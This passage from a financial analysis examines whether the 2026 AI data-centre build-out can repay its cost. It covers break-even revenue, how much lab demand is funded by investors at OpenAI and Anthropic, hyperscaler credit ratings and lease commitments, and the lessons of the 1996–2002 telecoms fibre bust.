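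| Gartner, October 2026 | $8.5 trillion in total by the end of 2030 | 12% return on announced spending |

Goldman Sachs' *Tracking Trillions* puts baseline spending at about $7.6 trillion from 2026 to 2031, with $5.1 trillion for computing equipment and $2.5 trillion for data centres and power. Under the formula, at 8% and with chips lasting six years and buildings 20, this spending would have to bring in about $1.36 trillion in cash in 2032. That would take $2.7 trillion of revenue if half of it is left as cash, or $4.1 trillion if a third is.

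Bain's $6 trillion therefore looks too high as a break-even point, but even $2.7 trillion is a lot. Gartner expects AI software, services and consumer products to bring in $4.4 trillion in 2030, with no more than 30%, or about $1.3 trillion, going to the owners of the infrastructure. Their revenue would then have to double in two years to reach $2.7 trillion. But estimates of AI revenue may miss some of the benefit, such as better-targeted advertising at Meta.

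Stock analysts are more optimistic. LPL's *Beyond the Numbers* (2026) finds that their forecasts imply a return on invested capital in the mid-teens, provided revenue grows by more than 30% a year from 2025 to 2030, which would nearly quadruple it. All three cloud businesses are growing faster than 30% now, but they would need to keep that up for years from a much larger base.

In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) assume that the latest dollar of investment just breaks even, and calculate how much more productive AI must become for that to be true. The answer is about 2.7 times, which in their model adds five percentage points to economic growth between now and 2030. This shows how large a productivity gain the companies are betting on, but it can't show that they are right, because the calculation assumes that the investment repays its cost.

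### When the shortage ends

Van Nieuwerburgh warns that high prices during a shortage are a poor guide to prices after the data centres now under construction open. His September paper, *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), gives enough detail to work out what a single chip must earn. A 200-megawatt campus costs about $8.2 billion, including $5.6 billion for computing equipment, and holds about 1,170 racks of 72 GPUs each. At an 8% return, with the same asset lives as before, the campus must bring in $1.48 billion a year before power and staff costs, or about $2.00 per GPU for every hour of the year.

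That assumes customers rent every chip all the time. In a pessimistic scenario from Goldman Sachs, data-centre occupancy falls to about 80% by the end of the decade. If the chips on this campus were busy 80% of the time, each would need to earn $2.50 per hour of use, while spare capacity was pushing prices down. In the bank's most optimistic scenario, demand exceeds supply through 2030.

Prices for AI output can fall a long way without reducing what a chip earns. Developers charge for output by the token, a small chunk of text. If the price of a token halves while better software doubles the number of tokens a chip produces in an hour, the chip earns as much as before. Catalyst's *Follow the Money* makes the return depend on how fast the cost of producing tokens falls relative to their price.

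AI token prices seem to be falling quickly, judging by figures from Bedrock, the AWS service that gives customers access to AI models. Bedrock's token volume grew nearly 17-fold in a year, while Fortune 500 companies' spending on it grew nearly sevenfold. If total spending also grew nearly sevenfold, the average price of a token fell by nearly 60%. A new chip can repay its cost at lower prices more easily than one from 2023.

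### Building because rivals build

Each company's spending can make sense on its own while the build-out as a whole loses money. Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to build a $100 billion data centre, and customers will pay a total of $150 billion, in today's money, for the service. A company that builds alone gains $50 billion. If both build, they split the customers and each loses $25 billion. But a company that doesn't build while its rival does loses $40 billion, because customers leave its existing business.

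| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Company builds | Loses $25 billion | Gains $50 billion |
| Company holds back | Loses $40 billion | No change |

Each company does better by building, whatever its rival does, so both build and each loses $25 billion. Their managers chose correctly, since holding back would have cost either company $15 billion more. But the two data centres together cost $200 billion and are worth $150 billion, so premise 2 is false for the build-out.

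Van Nieuwerburgh cites research by Rungcharoenkitkul on this kind of race, in which competition for future profits leads to very large investment despite great uncertainty. Jassy's remarks in October fit the pattern. He said it might be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, but "that's not the world that we live in". A company without rivals could wait for cheaper chips and clearer demand.

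The current shortage of capacity suggests that companies have not yet overbuilt. Jassy says customers use new capacity almost as fast as AWS installs it. But data centres take years to plan and build, so companies are deciding now how much capacity there will be in 2028 and 2029, and none of them controls how much its rivals add.

### Harm to search advertising

New AI services can also take revenue from a company's older products. Google's search revenue grew by 12% to $63.4 billion in the third quarter, compared with 17% growth in the second. Some investors fear that AI answers are replacing searches that carry advertisements. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% in a day, even though its cloud revenue had doubled.

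If search revenue had grown by 17% again, it would have been about $2.8 billion higher in the quarter, or $11 billion over a year. Alphabet's capital spending of $51.4 billion in that quarter has to bring in about $9 billion a year to repay its cost with an 8% return. If AI caused the whole slowdown and the lost search revenue never came back, that loss could cancel most or all of the return on the quarter's spending.

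But the loss counts against Alphabet's data centres only if Alphabet could have avoided it by not building them. If people would have moved to OpenAI's chatbot anyway, the spending may be preventing a larger loss of search revenue. One quarter of slower growth isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, or whether AI caused the slowdown at all.

### Slow adoption

Businesses may take longer to adopt AI than the chips last. Jassy said that about 85% of the world's IT spending still goes on systems at companies' own sites, and that moving most of it to the cloud will take 10 to 20 years. A server bought in 2026 will reach the end of its six-year life in 2032, so Amazon will have to buy more servers to profit from the later years of that shift.

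Delay is expensive for short-lived equipment. If servers stand idle for their first year, they must earn 25% more in each of the other five to give the same 8% return. If they stand idle for two years, they must earn 63% more in each of the other four. Servers aren't standing idle now. The sevenfold rise in Fortune 500 spending on Bedrock suggests that large companies are adopting AI quickly, though Jassy also says they are very early in using it at scale. Faster adoption may not be enough to repay the cost. *AI spending is racing toward $1.5T a year* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Bain doesn't expect gains in business productivity alone to pay for the build-out.

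### Proposals to pace AI development

Fitzgerald's forecast of $1 trillion in spending for 2027 assumes no serious "pacing" of AI. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation to pace AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause, but under his proposal governments could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

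A 90-day wait is only about 4% of a server's six-year life, and the owner could use the machines for other work in the meantime. A government order that stopped a large training run for a year would do more damage, particularly to a data centre designed for training. It would have less effect on inference (running finished models for customers), which already accounts for well over half of AWS's AI revenue.

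Slower development could improve the return on equipment that companies have already bought. Existing chips would hold their value longer if the models that need newer chips arrived later, and rules that applied to every developer would reduce the pressure to build before rivals do. Companies that had already paid for capacity because they expected much stronger models by 2028 would have the most to lose.

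## How much AI demand is paid for with investors' money

AI labs are among the cloud companies' largest customers, and they pay for some of their computing with money from investors, including state funds. Part of the rapid growth in cloud revenue therefore comes from investors' money rather than from the people and businesses that use AI.

Suppose a state fund buys $1 billion of new shares in a lab. The lab spends the money on computing from Microsoft, and Microsoft reports $1 billion in revenue. If the lab also signs a contract for later years, Microsoft adds the contract's value to its backlog, the contracted revenue it has not yet earned. Managers cite revenue growth and backlog as reasons to build more data centres. Investors see strong demand for AI and become more willing to buy shares in labs, which gives the labs more to spend on computing. Buying existing shares does not start this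 loop, because the money goes to the seller instead of the lab.

Suppose a lab collects $40 billion a year from customers and pays a cloud company $60 billion for computing, with no other costs. The cloud company reports $60 billion in revenue, of which $40 billion is final demand, meaning money from people who use the AI, and $20 billion is investors' money. If investors stopped buying the lab's shares and it had no savings, it would have to cut its computing by a third. If its customers paid 50% more, it would not need investors' money.

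### OpenAI's cash burn

OpenAI depends on investors more than the invented lab does. According to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, it expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and a cash burn (spending minus money coming in) of $45 billion. Its spending should therefore be about $80 billion, with investors covering 56% of it. The figures for 2025 come from 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information.

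| Billions of dollars | Revenue | Cash burn | Investors' share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented lab | 40 | 20 | 33% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 13 | 8 | 38% |
| OpenAI, 2026 (expected) | 35 | 45 | 56% |
| OpenAI, 2027 (its forecast) | 105 | 40 | 28% |

These shares are approximate because they treat revenue as cash received. They also cover all of OpenAI's spending, including staff, a custom chip and a consumer device. In February, OpenAI had expected to burn only $25 billion in 2026.

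OpenAI's longer-term plan resembles the invented lab's. In July, OpenAI projected that it would burn $278 billion in cash and spend $856 billion on computing from 2026 to 2030, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). In February, it had told investors that computing would cost $600 billion. If the whole cash burn went on computing, investors would pay for about a third of the computing bill.

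The forecast for 2027 already looks doubtful. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal target. The Wall Street Journal reported these figures and attributed the stagnation partly to the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model (cited in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). Revenue grew by 50% between the second and third quarters, but customers have not increased their spending since, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

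Annualised revenue, or run rate, is the revenue of a recent period extended to a full year. Companies calculate it differently. In early October OpenAI's run rate turned out to be approaching $50 billion, not the figure of about $70 billion that had circulated for weeks. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up: The Other Side of the Headline*, explain that Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners and OpenAI does not, so investors had scaled up OpenAI's figure to compare the two.

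OpenAI's quarterly revenue can still grow while its run rate is flat. It was $10 billion in the third quarter, and a run rate of $50 billion implies $12.5 billion in the fourth. But reaching $105 billion in 2027 would require much faster growth. If the run rate is still $50 billion in January, it would have to rise by about 12% a month, to around $190 billion by the end of the year. If revenue stayed at $50 billion while spending rose to the $145 billion that the forecast implies, investors would have to cover $95 billion of that spending, or 66%.

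OpenAI could pay its bills for some time without new investors. A source told Fortune that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for three years at the forecast cash burn of $40 billion a year, but only about 16 months at $95 billion a year. But OpenAI is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even though it has already lowered both the amount and the valuation it wants.

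### Anthropic's cash surplus

Anthropic's customers now pay for its computing. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. It spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to develop future models (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*), together about 74% of revenue. Operations brought in $3.93 billion in cash, and capital spending took only $482 million of it, according to the prospectus for the company's share offering (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the second quarter (Wheatley, 2026, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*).

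Anthropic's reported loss of $80 billion for the same half-year seems to contradict these figures, but most of it involved no cash. Anthropic had issued notes that investors could convert into shares, and as the company became more valuable, accounting rules required it to record the notes' rising value as a loss. Similarly, a $34 billion accounting charge made up most of its $42 billion loss in 2025, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026).

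Anthropic has also used only about $10 billion of investors' money in its history, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Its share offering in November 2026 added $81 billion according to Landymore, or more than $100 billion according to Dina. The larger figure may include shares sold on top of the base offering.

Anthropic's computing bills will grow whether or not its revenue does. Tully counts seven contracts worth $630 billion, of which Anthropic cannot cancel 70%, or $441 billion. Other estimates range from $475 billion for cloud services alone to about $800 billion with chip leases included. If the $441 billion were spread evenly over seven years, Anthropic would owe $63 billion a year. That is almost three times its second-quarter computing spending and nearly all of its third-quarter revenue, both at annual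 rates.

Most of Anthropic's customers pay by use and can leave with little or no notice. In June its backlog, the amount customers had committed to spend, was $10.8 billion, and it had promised its cloud suppliers more than 40 times that amount. If every customer left, its cash, now over $200 billion, would cover about three years of the $63 billion annual payments.

### What the labs mean to the cloud companies

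OpenAI supplied $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, about 11% of the total (Bishop 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, citing Microsoft's quarterly filing). OpenAI's own revenue that quarter was also about $10 billion, so Microsoft alone received about as much from OpenAI as OpenAI earned from all its customers.

If investors funded 56% of OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, the same share as for its spending as a whole, then Microsoft received $5.6 billion of investors' money in the quarter. That is only 6% of Microsoft's $92.3 billion in revenue, but it matters more for growth. Microsoft's cloud revenue rose 30% to $63.9 billion, about $14.7 billion more than a year earlier, according to its *FY27 Q1* results. Investors' money from OpenAI could account for as much as 38% of that increase, though the true share must be lower because OpenAI was already a large customer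 in 2025.

The labs make up a larger share of the backlog than of revenue. Microsoft's commercial backlog reached $677 billion in September, up 73% in a year. In January, when the backlog was $625 billion, Microsoft told analysts that about 45% came from OpenAI. At that share, OpenAI would now account for about $305 billion, or more than seven years of its payments at the current rate.

AWS had a backlog of $496 billion in the second quarter, according to VectorShift's *The call in brief*. Amazon said in its first-quarter results that Anthropic would take up to five gigawatts of its Trainium AI chips and OpenAI about two, but it has not published the two labs' share of the backlog. Amazon had more than $225 billion in revenue commitments for Trainium by April, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026). That would be about 45% of the second-quarter backlog, but it includes commitments from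 other customers, such as Uber, and some of it may not count as backlog.

The labs' own figures show how much AI demand depends on them. Anthropic has committed to pay at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI business. Earlier this year, OpenAI expected its computing agreements to cost about $750 billion by 2030. Together with Anthropic's $475 billion of cloud commitments, that comes to more than $1.2 trillion. This is slightly more than the combined backlogs of Microsoft and AWS, though much of the money will go to other suppliers.

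A long contract protects the cloud company only if the customer can pay. Amazon's Andy Jassy says that AWS's servers break even in under three years and that the contracts for them run for five or more. An AI lab could therefore fail in the fourth year of such a contract without causing Amazon a loss on the servers. If it failed in the second year, Amazon would have to find another customer, probably at a lower price.

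Smaller companies are less able to absorb such a failure. *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026) reports that in the third quarter the largest customer supplied 30% of revenue at CoreWeave and 33% at Nebius, another neocloud. The filings identify these customers only by letter, but investors seem to treat CoreWeave as dependent on OpenAI. CoreWeave's shares fell by 8% on 8 October, when OpenAI's lower run rate became known, and by 12% on 4 December, after the reports of flat revenue. Nvidia's troubles may have contributed to the second fall, since its chief executive had faced a Senate hearing the day before.

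### Investors who are also suppliers

State funds have invested in both labs: GIC and Qatar's fund in Anthropic, MGX in OpenAI, and Temasek in both.

But most of the labs' funding comes from investors that aren't state-owned. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March, and Anthropic raised $30 billion in February, $65 billion in May and at least $81 billion in November. Together they raised about $300 billion in one year. State-owned investors of all kinds put $15.2 billion into AI in 2025. If they tripled that in 2026 and gave all of it to these two labs, they would supply only about 15% of the $300 billion.

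Cloud companies and chip makers are an important part of the rest. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Large cloud companies had already promised about $15 billion of the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in May, according to *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). Amazon supplied $5 billion of this and may invest up to $20 billion more if milestones are met. It also offers Anthropic a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

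An investment tied to an order works like a discount with a chance of profit. Suppose Microsoft invests the full $5 billion, Anthropic buys the full $30 billion of computing, and Microsoft's shares in Anthropic then become worthless. Microsoft has in effect sold the computing for $25 billion, 17% less than the stated price. It would still report $30 billion in revenue and record the loss on the shares separately. If the shares rise instead, Microsoft earns more than from the sale alone.

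Chip makers support weaker customers in other ways too. Broadcom, which works with Google on its TPU chips, has guaranteed $29 billion of the debt of a company that leases Google's chips to Anthropic. In its latest quarter, Nvidia sold $47.5 billion of data-centre products, 44% of its data-centre sales, to neoclouds and AI labs. Tunguz (2026) says in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* that these customers need Nvidia's balance sheet, and that their share of sales fell from 45.3% the previous quarter as Nvidia tightened its financing terms. A change of about one percentage point in one quarter is weak evidence that the sales depend on the financing, because the timing of deliveries alone could cause it.

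These stakes can also raise a cloud company's reported profit without bringing in any cash. Suppose a cloud company owns 10% of a lab worth $200 billion, and a state fund then buys new shares at a price that values the existing ones at $400 billion. The cloud company's stake rises from $20 billion to $40 billion, and under some accounting methods the company reports the $20 billion gain as profit. To buy servers with that gain, it would have to sell shares or borrow against them.

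Such gains make profits hard to compare from year to year. Amazon (2026) recorded a $9.5 billion gain before tax on Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025. Its net profit fell from $21.2 billion in that quarter to $20.7 billion a year later, although its operating profit, which excludes such gains, rose by 61%. Microsoft's investments in OpenAI instead increased its profit growth. They reduced net profit by $3.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and added $0.2 billion a year later, so reported net profit grew by 32%, compared with 18% excluding OpenAI. Operating profit is the better guide to the cloud business at both companies, though it still includes what the labs pay for computing.

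### Circular or early

State funds' purchases do less to justify hyperscaler spending when the money returns to hyperscalers as revenue. If GIC's money lets Anthropic rent more servers from Amazon, that rent is not independent evidence that GIC was right to expect demand. Critics such as Zitron (*The AI Demand Bubble*, 2026) go further and regard the demand itself as a bubble.

State funds supply too little of the money to have created much of the demand, but they can still misread it. A fund that buys AI shares because cloud revenue is growing quickly may be relying on growth that other investors paid for, and its purchase then encourages the next investor to do the same.

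The usual reply is that young companies spend before they earn. A restaurant owner uses savings to build a kitchen before serving a meal. The builder's income is still real, but whether the restaurant was worth building depends on how many diners come later.

Anthropic is the best example of customer revenue catching up with computing costs. In the last quarter of 2025 it earned 69 cents for every dollar it spent on computing, so investors had to cover the rest. By the second quarter of 2026 it was earning $2.08. The revenue doesn't come from a handful of large buyers, since the number of businesses paying Anthropic more than $100,000 a year grew from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900 in its October 2026 prospectus. Business demand also grew at Amazon, where customers spent more on Bedrock in the second quarter than in all previous quarters combined, according to Amazon's *Net sales increased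 20% year-over-year*.

Some of this revenue may still come from investors. A start-up that sells an AI coding tool might pay Anthropic out of venture capital, and Anthropic would count it as an ordinary customer. Anthropic has also taken business customers from OpenAI, so not all of its growth is new demand. And about 80% of its computing costs in the first half of 2026 were for developing future models, which its present customers don't directly need. If Anthropic slowed that research, it would need fewer new servers, even if its sales kept growing.

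The next year or two of results should show whether customers are replacing investors.

| Figure | Latest | If customers are catching up | If investors are still paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors' share of OpenAI's spending | 56% in 2026 | Falls to about 28% in 2027 | Stays above half |
| Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing | $2.08 | Stays well above $1 as its contracts take effect | Falls towards $1 or below |
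| Anthropic's own backlog | $10.8 billion | Grows faster than its promises to suppliers | Stays small while those promises grow |
| Microsoft's revenue from everyone except OpenAI | About $82 billion a quarter | Grows as fast as the total | Grows much more slowly than the total |

The last row could be included only because Microsoft reports what OpenAI pays it. Amazon's results don't separate Anthropic and OpenAI from AWS's other customers, so outsiders can't tell how fast AWS would have grown without them.

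## What strong balance sheets show and do not show

Companies that build data centres have to pay their suppliers, landlords and lenders even if the AI labs can't pay for their computing. Premise 3 is that these companies can do so. Jane Atherton said that some of them have balance sheets among the strongest in the world. This is true of Microsoft and Alphabet, but the claim is weaker for Amazon and Meta, and wrong for Oracle and the neoclouds. Even for the strongest companies, being able to pay for a project doesn't make it worth its cost.

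### Debt, earnings and ratings

The simplest test of a balance sheet is net debt, which is a company's debt minus its cash. A company that owes $100 billion and holds $90 billion in cash has net debt of $10 billion. ABF Journal describes the four largest hyperscalers as rich in cash, with low net debt for their size even though they have borrowed a lot.

A company that earns more can carry more debt, so analysts also divide debt by a year's EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation). EBITDA is roughly what the business makes before paying for interest, tax and new equipment. A company with $200 billion of debt and $100 billion of EBITDA has a ratio of two.

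Interest coverage is profit divided by interest. Alphabet made an operating profit of $40.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). If it owed $300 billion at 6%, the interest would be $4.5 billion a quarter, which its profit would cover nine times.

Rating agencies weigh these measures, along with the state of the business, and publish an opinion on how likely the borrower is to repay. S&P's grades run from AAA down through AA, A and BBB, and investors call anything lower "junk". Moody's equivalents are Aaa, Aa, A and Baa.

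The group is strong by these standards. In mid-2026 Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had about $770 billion of debt by Moody's measure. These five companies and CoreWeave generated $644 billion in cash after dividends in the year to June, according to 金融界's *穆迪预计美五大云厂商及CoreWeave明年资本支出超1万亿美元* (2026). If they stopped investing, they could repay the debt in about 14 months.

The companies differ a good deal, though. The S&P ratings below come from *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells* (2026), except for Oracle's, which S&P cut in July according to PPC Land (2026). The Moody's ratings come from its own *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026). The last column draws mainly on Nangle (2026), in *Are credit rating agencies getting fed up with hyperscalers?*

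| Company | S&P rating, mid-2026 | Moody's rating, February 2026 | Free cash flow | Room before S&P might downgrade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | AAA | Aaa | $18.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | Debt and similar commitments of up to about one year's EBITDA |
| Alphabet | AA+ | Aa2 | $19.7 billion in the year to September 2026 | A great deal |
| Amazon | AA | A1 | −$42.4 billion in the year to September 2026 | Could run out by 2027 unless earnings rise or spending slows |
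| Meta | AA− | Aa3 | Negative in the third quarter of 2026 | Less than in the past |
| Oracle | BBB− | Baa2 | Nearly −$42 billion forecast for the year to May 2027 | Debt of up to 4.5 times EBITDA, with a ratio in the mid-fours forecast |

Microsoft has the lowest debt limit because it has the highest credit rating to lose. At a ratio of one it might drop from AAA to AA+, but it would still be a far safer borrower than Oracle. Amazon could also fall from AA to A without much trouble. Oracle's next step down is junk, and many bond funds are not allowed to hold junk bonds.

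EBITDA leaves out depreciation, so it makes companies whose equipment wears out quickly look financially stronger than they are. A pipeline company could use most of its EBITDA to pay lenders for decades, while a cloud company with the same debt and EBITDA has to keep buying new servers.

### From $209 billion to $62 billion

Fitzgerald puts the four hyperscalers' combined free cash flow at $62 billion for the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. The total for the year to June 2026 was $151 billion, so free cash flow in the third quarter was about $88 billion lower than in the same quarter of 2025. Another drop of that size in the fourth quarter would take the yearly total below zero.

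Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. Over the year, Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion, according to Chittum, and Alphabet's fell by 73%. Microsoft and Meta must therefore have generated about $85 billion in free cash flow between them.

S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 at all four companies, as well as at Oracle and SpaceX, with no recovery until 2029. The forecast may prove wrong for Microsoft, whose free cash flow was still clearly positive in the third quarter.

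Amazon says it can fund its plan, and its accounts support this. It reports that its operations brought in $161.4 billion in the year to June, 33% more than a year earlier. The deficit comes from investment, which managers can reduce. Cutting the $220 billion planned for 2026 by a fifth would save $44 billion, enough to close a deficit the size of last year's.

Alphabet raised money from outside investors in the third quarter by selling $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of new shares. The total was more than four times its cash shortfall for the quarter, but Alphabet still planned $63–73 billion of capital spending over the next three months. Its long-term debt was nearly six times as large as a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's *自由现金流首次转负，科技巨头AI投资引发担忧* (2026). In July PPC Land reported that Alphabet had raised $85 billion in a share offering to fund AI computing, with backing from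 Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's investment company.

A state fund that bought some of these new shares gave Alphabet cash to spend, unlike one that bought existing shares. But the $85 billion is more than twice what Temasek's AI holdings would gain over five years if its portfolio stayed at today's size. Alphabet could also have borrowed much of the money instead. Selling shares kept its debt lower and its lenders safer, but left existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company.

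### Promises that are not yet debt

By the end of September, Alphabet had also promised to make $924 billion of future purchases, about 4.6 times its planned capital spending for 2026. According to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026), these contracts cover chips, servers, electricity and video rights. Alphabet had another $152 billion in leases that had not begun and other obligations, including $130.5 billion in data-centre and energy leases. It had also given $98.5 billion in guarantees and similar support for other companies' data centres and power equipment.

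The $924 billion is not comparable to Alphabet's debts, because Alphabet owes a chip supplier nothing until the supplier delivers, and it then has the chips. Many of these purchases will also appear as capital spending in later years, so adding the commitments to a forecast of capital spending would count those purchases twice. The commitments do show how much future spending Alphabet can no longer freely cancel. Its customers have committed to spend much less with it, $567.7 billion, but that figure excludes most of its future revenue from search advertising.

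Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle together had $2.8 trillion of such commitments in mid-2026, up from $350 billion in 2023, according to Moody's figures reported in All-Weather Media's *Moody's warns of AI credit risks* (2026). About $1 trillion of this was for data-centre leases that had not begun, up from $662 billion at the end of 2025.

A lease can commit a company to much more than its accounts record, as Meta's lease in Louisiana does. Meta owns 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that should cost $41 billion in total, so its share is about $8 billion. The other investors provide the rest. Meta will rent the buildings, starting in 2028 in Texas and 2029 in Louisiana.

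The Louisiana lease runs for only four years, at a total cost of $12.3 billion, but Meta can renew it for up to 20 years. The other owners would be unlikely to finance such a specialised building for a tenant who might leave after four years, so Meta gave them a residual value guarantee. If Meta leaves and the buildings are worth less than an agreed amount, it may have to pay the difference. The agreed amount starts at about $28 billion and falls over time. If it had fallen to $24 billion when Meta left, and the buildings would then sell for $15 billion, Meta would owe up to $9 billion.

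Meta therefore has to pay substantial rent if it stays, or a substantial sum on its guarantee if it leaves and the buildings have not held their value. American accounting rules allow it to record neither as a liability. It must count rent for the renewal years only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's takes to mean a chance of more than 70%, and it must record a payout on the guarantee only if one is probable. At the end of 2025 Meta judged that a payout was not probable and recorded no liability for the guarantee.

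Rating agencies try to look past these rules, but they don't all do it in the same way.

| Obligation | Can the company avoid it? | How the agencies treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Spending plans without a contract | Yes, by changing the plan | They forecast its effect on cash flow |
| Orders for chips, servers and power | Sometimes, by delaying delivery or paying a fee | Moody's mostly leaves them out of debt, while S&P added $13 billion for Oracle, largely for power |
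| Leases that have not begun | Rarely, though it may find another tenant | Moody's adds them to debt when they begin, while S&P's debt calculation for Oracle takes in $260 billion of leases due to start by fiscal 2029 |
| Lease renewals | Yes, but a guarantee may then fall due | Moody's may add the payments it thinks likely |
| Guarantees for other companies | No, but it pays only if the other company fails | S&P assesses them case by case |

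These ways out work best during a shortage, when other buyers will take unwanted chips or an empty data centre, but companies are most likely to need them when demand for AI falls. Many companies will then want to cancel at once, and few will want to take over their contracts. A borrower that Alphabet has guaranteed is also most likely to fail when Alphabet's own data centres are earning least. S&P warned, as reported by 鲍 in *标普罕见拉响AI基建信用警报*, that one company's default would spread to everyone who had lent to it, guaranteed its assets or was waiting for it to pay.

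The agencies also don't know the full amount of debt. Mark Habib, who leads S&P's work on digital infrastructure, said in October that it was "safe to assume" there was more than S&P could see, because companies don't have to report all of it. He nevertheless saw no reason to change any ratings (Jones, 2026, *Top hyperscalers likely to have more AI-linked debt than now known*).

### Who takes the loss

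Shareholders get only what is left after lenders are paid, so they lose money first. Suppose two companies each build a data centre that turns out to be worth $20 billion less than it cost. One has $1,000 billion of assets and $100 billion of debt, and the other has $50 billion of assets and $40 billion of debt.

| | Strong company | Weak company |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the data centre | $20 billion | $20 billion |
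| Shareholders lose | $20 billion, or 2% of their stake | $10 billion, or everything |
| Lenders lose | Nothing | $10 billion, or 25% of their loans |

If a company with a strong balance sheet and one with a weak balance sheet waste the same amount, the strong company's shareholders bear the whole loss and its lenders are safe. A high credit rating therefore means that Alphabet's bondholders are likely to be repaid, but a shareholder such as Temasek can't use it to judge whether Alphabet's data centres are worth building. The rating does mean that a bad project is unlikely to wipe out Alphabet's shareholders. Temasek's stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic don't have this protection, because Microsoft's balance sheet supports Microsoft's debts, not the value of shares in its customers.

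A hyperscaler can absorb very large losses. Meta's Reality Labs division, which makes virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses, lost more than $70 billion between late 2020 and late 2025, and Meta still made large profits. If 40% of the four hyperscalers' planned spending for 2026 proved worthless, the loss would be about $290 billion, or five to six months of the cash flow that Moody's measured for the larger group. If they also lost 40% of $1 trillion of spending in each of the next two years, the total would be about $1.1 trillion, or about 20 months of cash flow. They could probably survive this, but a slump that severe would also reduce the cash coming in.

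The ratings aren't independent evidence for premise 2, because S&P partly assumes it when setting them. S&P's analysts often see information that companies don't publish, but they found that none of the six big spenders puts a figure on its return from AI. Nangle reports that S&P therefore assumes in its main forecast that the companies know what they are doing and the investment works out. Anyone who cites Alphabet's AA+ rating as proof that the data centres are sound is relying on that assumption.

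Plentiful cash can encourage bad projects. The economist Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that managers with more cash than good projects tend to spend the excess instead of paying it out to shareholders, since they don't need to persuade a lender or a new investor. His main example was the oil industry, which kept spending on exploration when the returns were below the cost of capital. At Meta, outside shareholders couldn't stop the company's AI spending even if they objected, because Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes.

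Jensen's argument fit the hyperscalers better two years ago than it does now. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta no longer have cash left over each quarter, and Alphabet has to convince investors to buy its bonds and new shares. Those investors can refuse, although they could be wrong too.

### The telecoms build-out of 1996–2002

After the United States opened its telephone markets to more competition in 1996, telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. Executives said internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, but it was doubling about once a year. By 2002 most of the new fibre carried no traffic, prices had collapsed, and many of the builders were bankrupt.

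Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, went bankrupt in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. Its shareholders lost everything and its lenders lost most of their money. In 2003 ST Telemedia bought 61.5% of the company for $250 million, which valued all its shares at about $400 million, although the network had cost many billions to build. ST Telemedia is the Temasek company that sold its stake in the data-centre operator STT GDC in 2026. The bankruptcy did not change the network, but the new owner needed much less revenue to earn a return on what it had paid.

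Critics of debt-funded data centres have this history in mind, and it fits the neoclouds quite well. The neoclouds too have borrowed to build capacity for a few customers, some of whom depend on investors. Their position is worse in one way, because chips have a shorter useful life than fibre. Fibre can carry traffic for decades, so ST Telemedia had plenty of time to find customers for it, but someone who bought a bankrupt neocloud's chips in their fourth year might get only two years of use from them. Their position is better in another way, because today's data centres have customers waiting, while much of the fibre never had any.

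Defenders of the hyperscalers can point to Verizon and SBC, two large regional phone companies that collected monthly payments from millions of households and survived the telecoms crash. Amazon's retail business and Alphabet's search engine provide similar but greater protection against losses.

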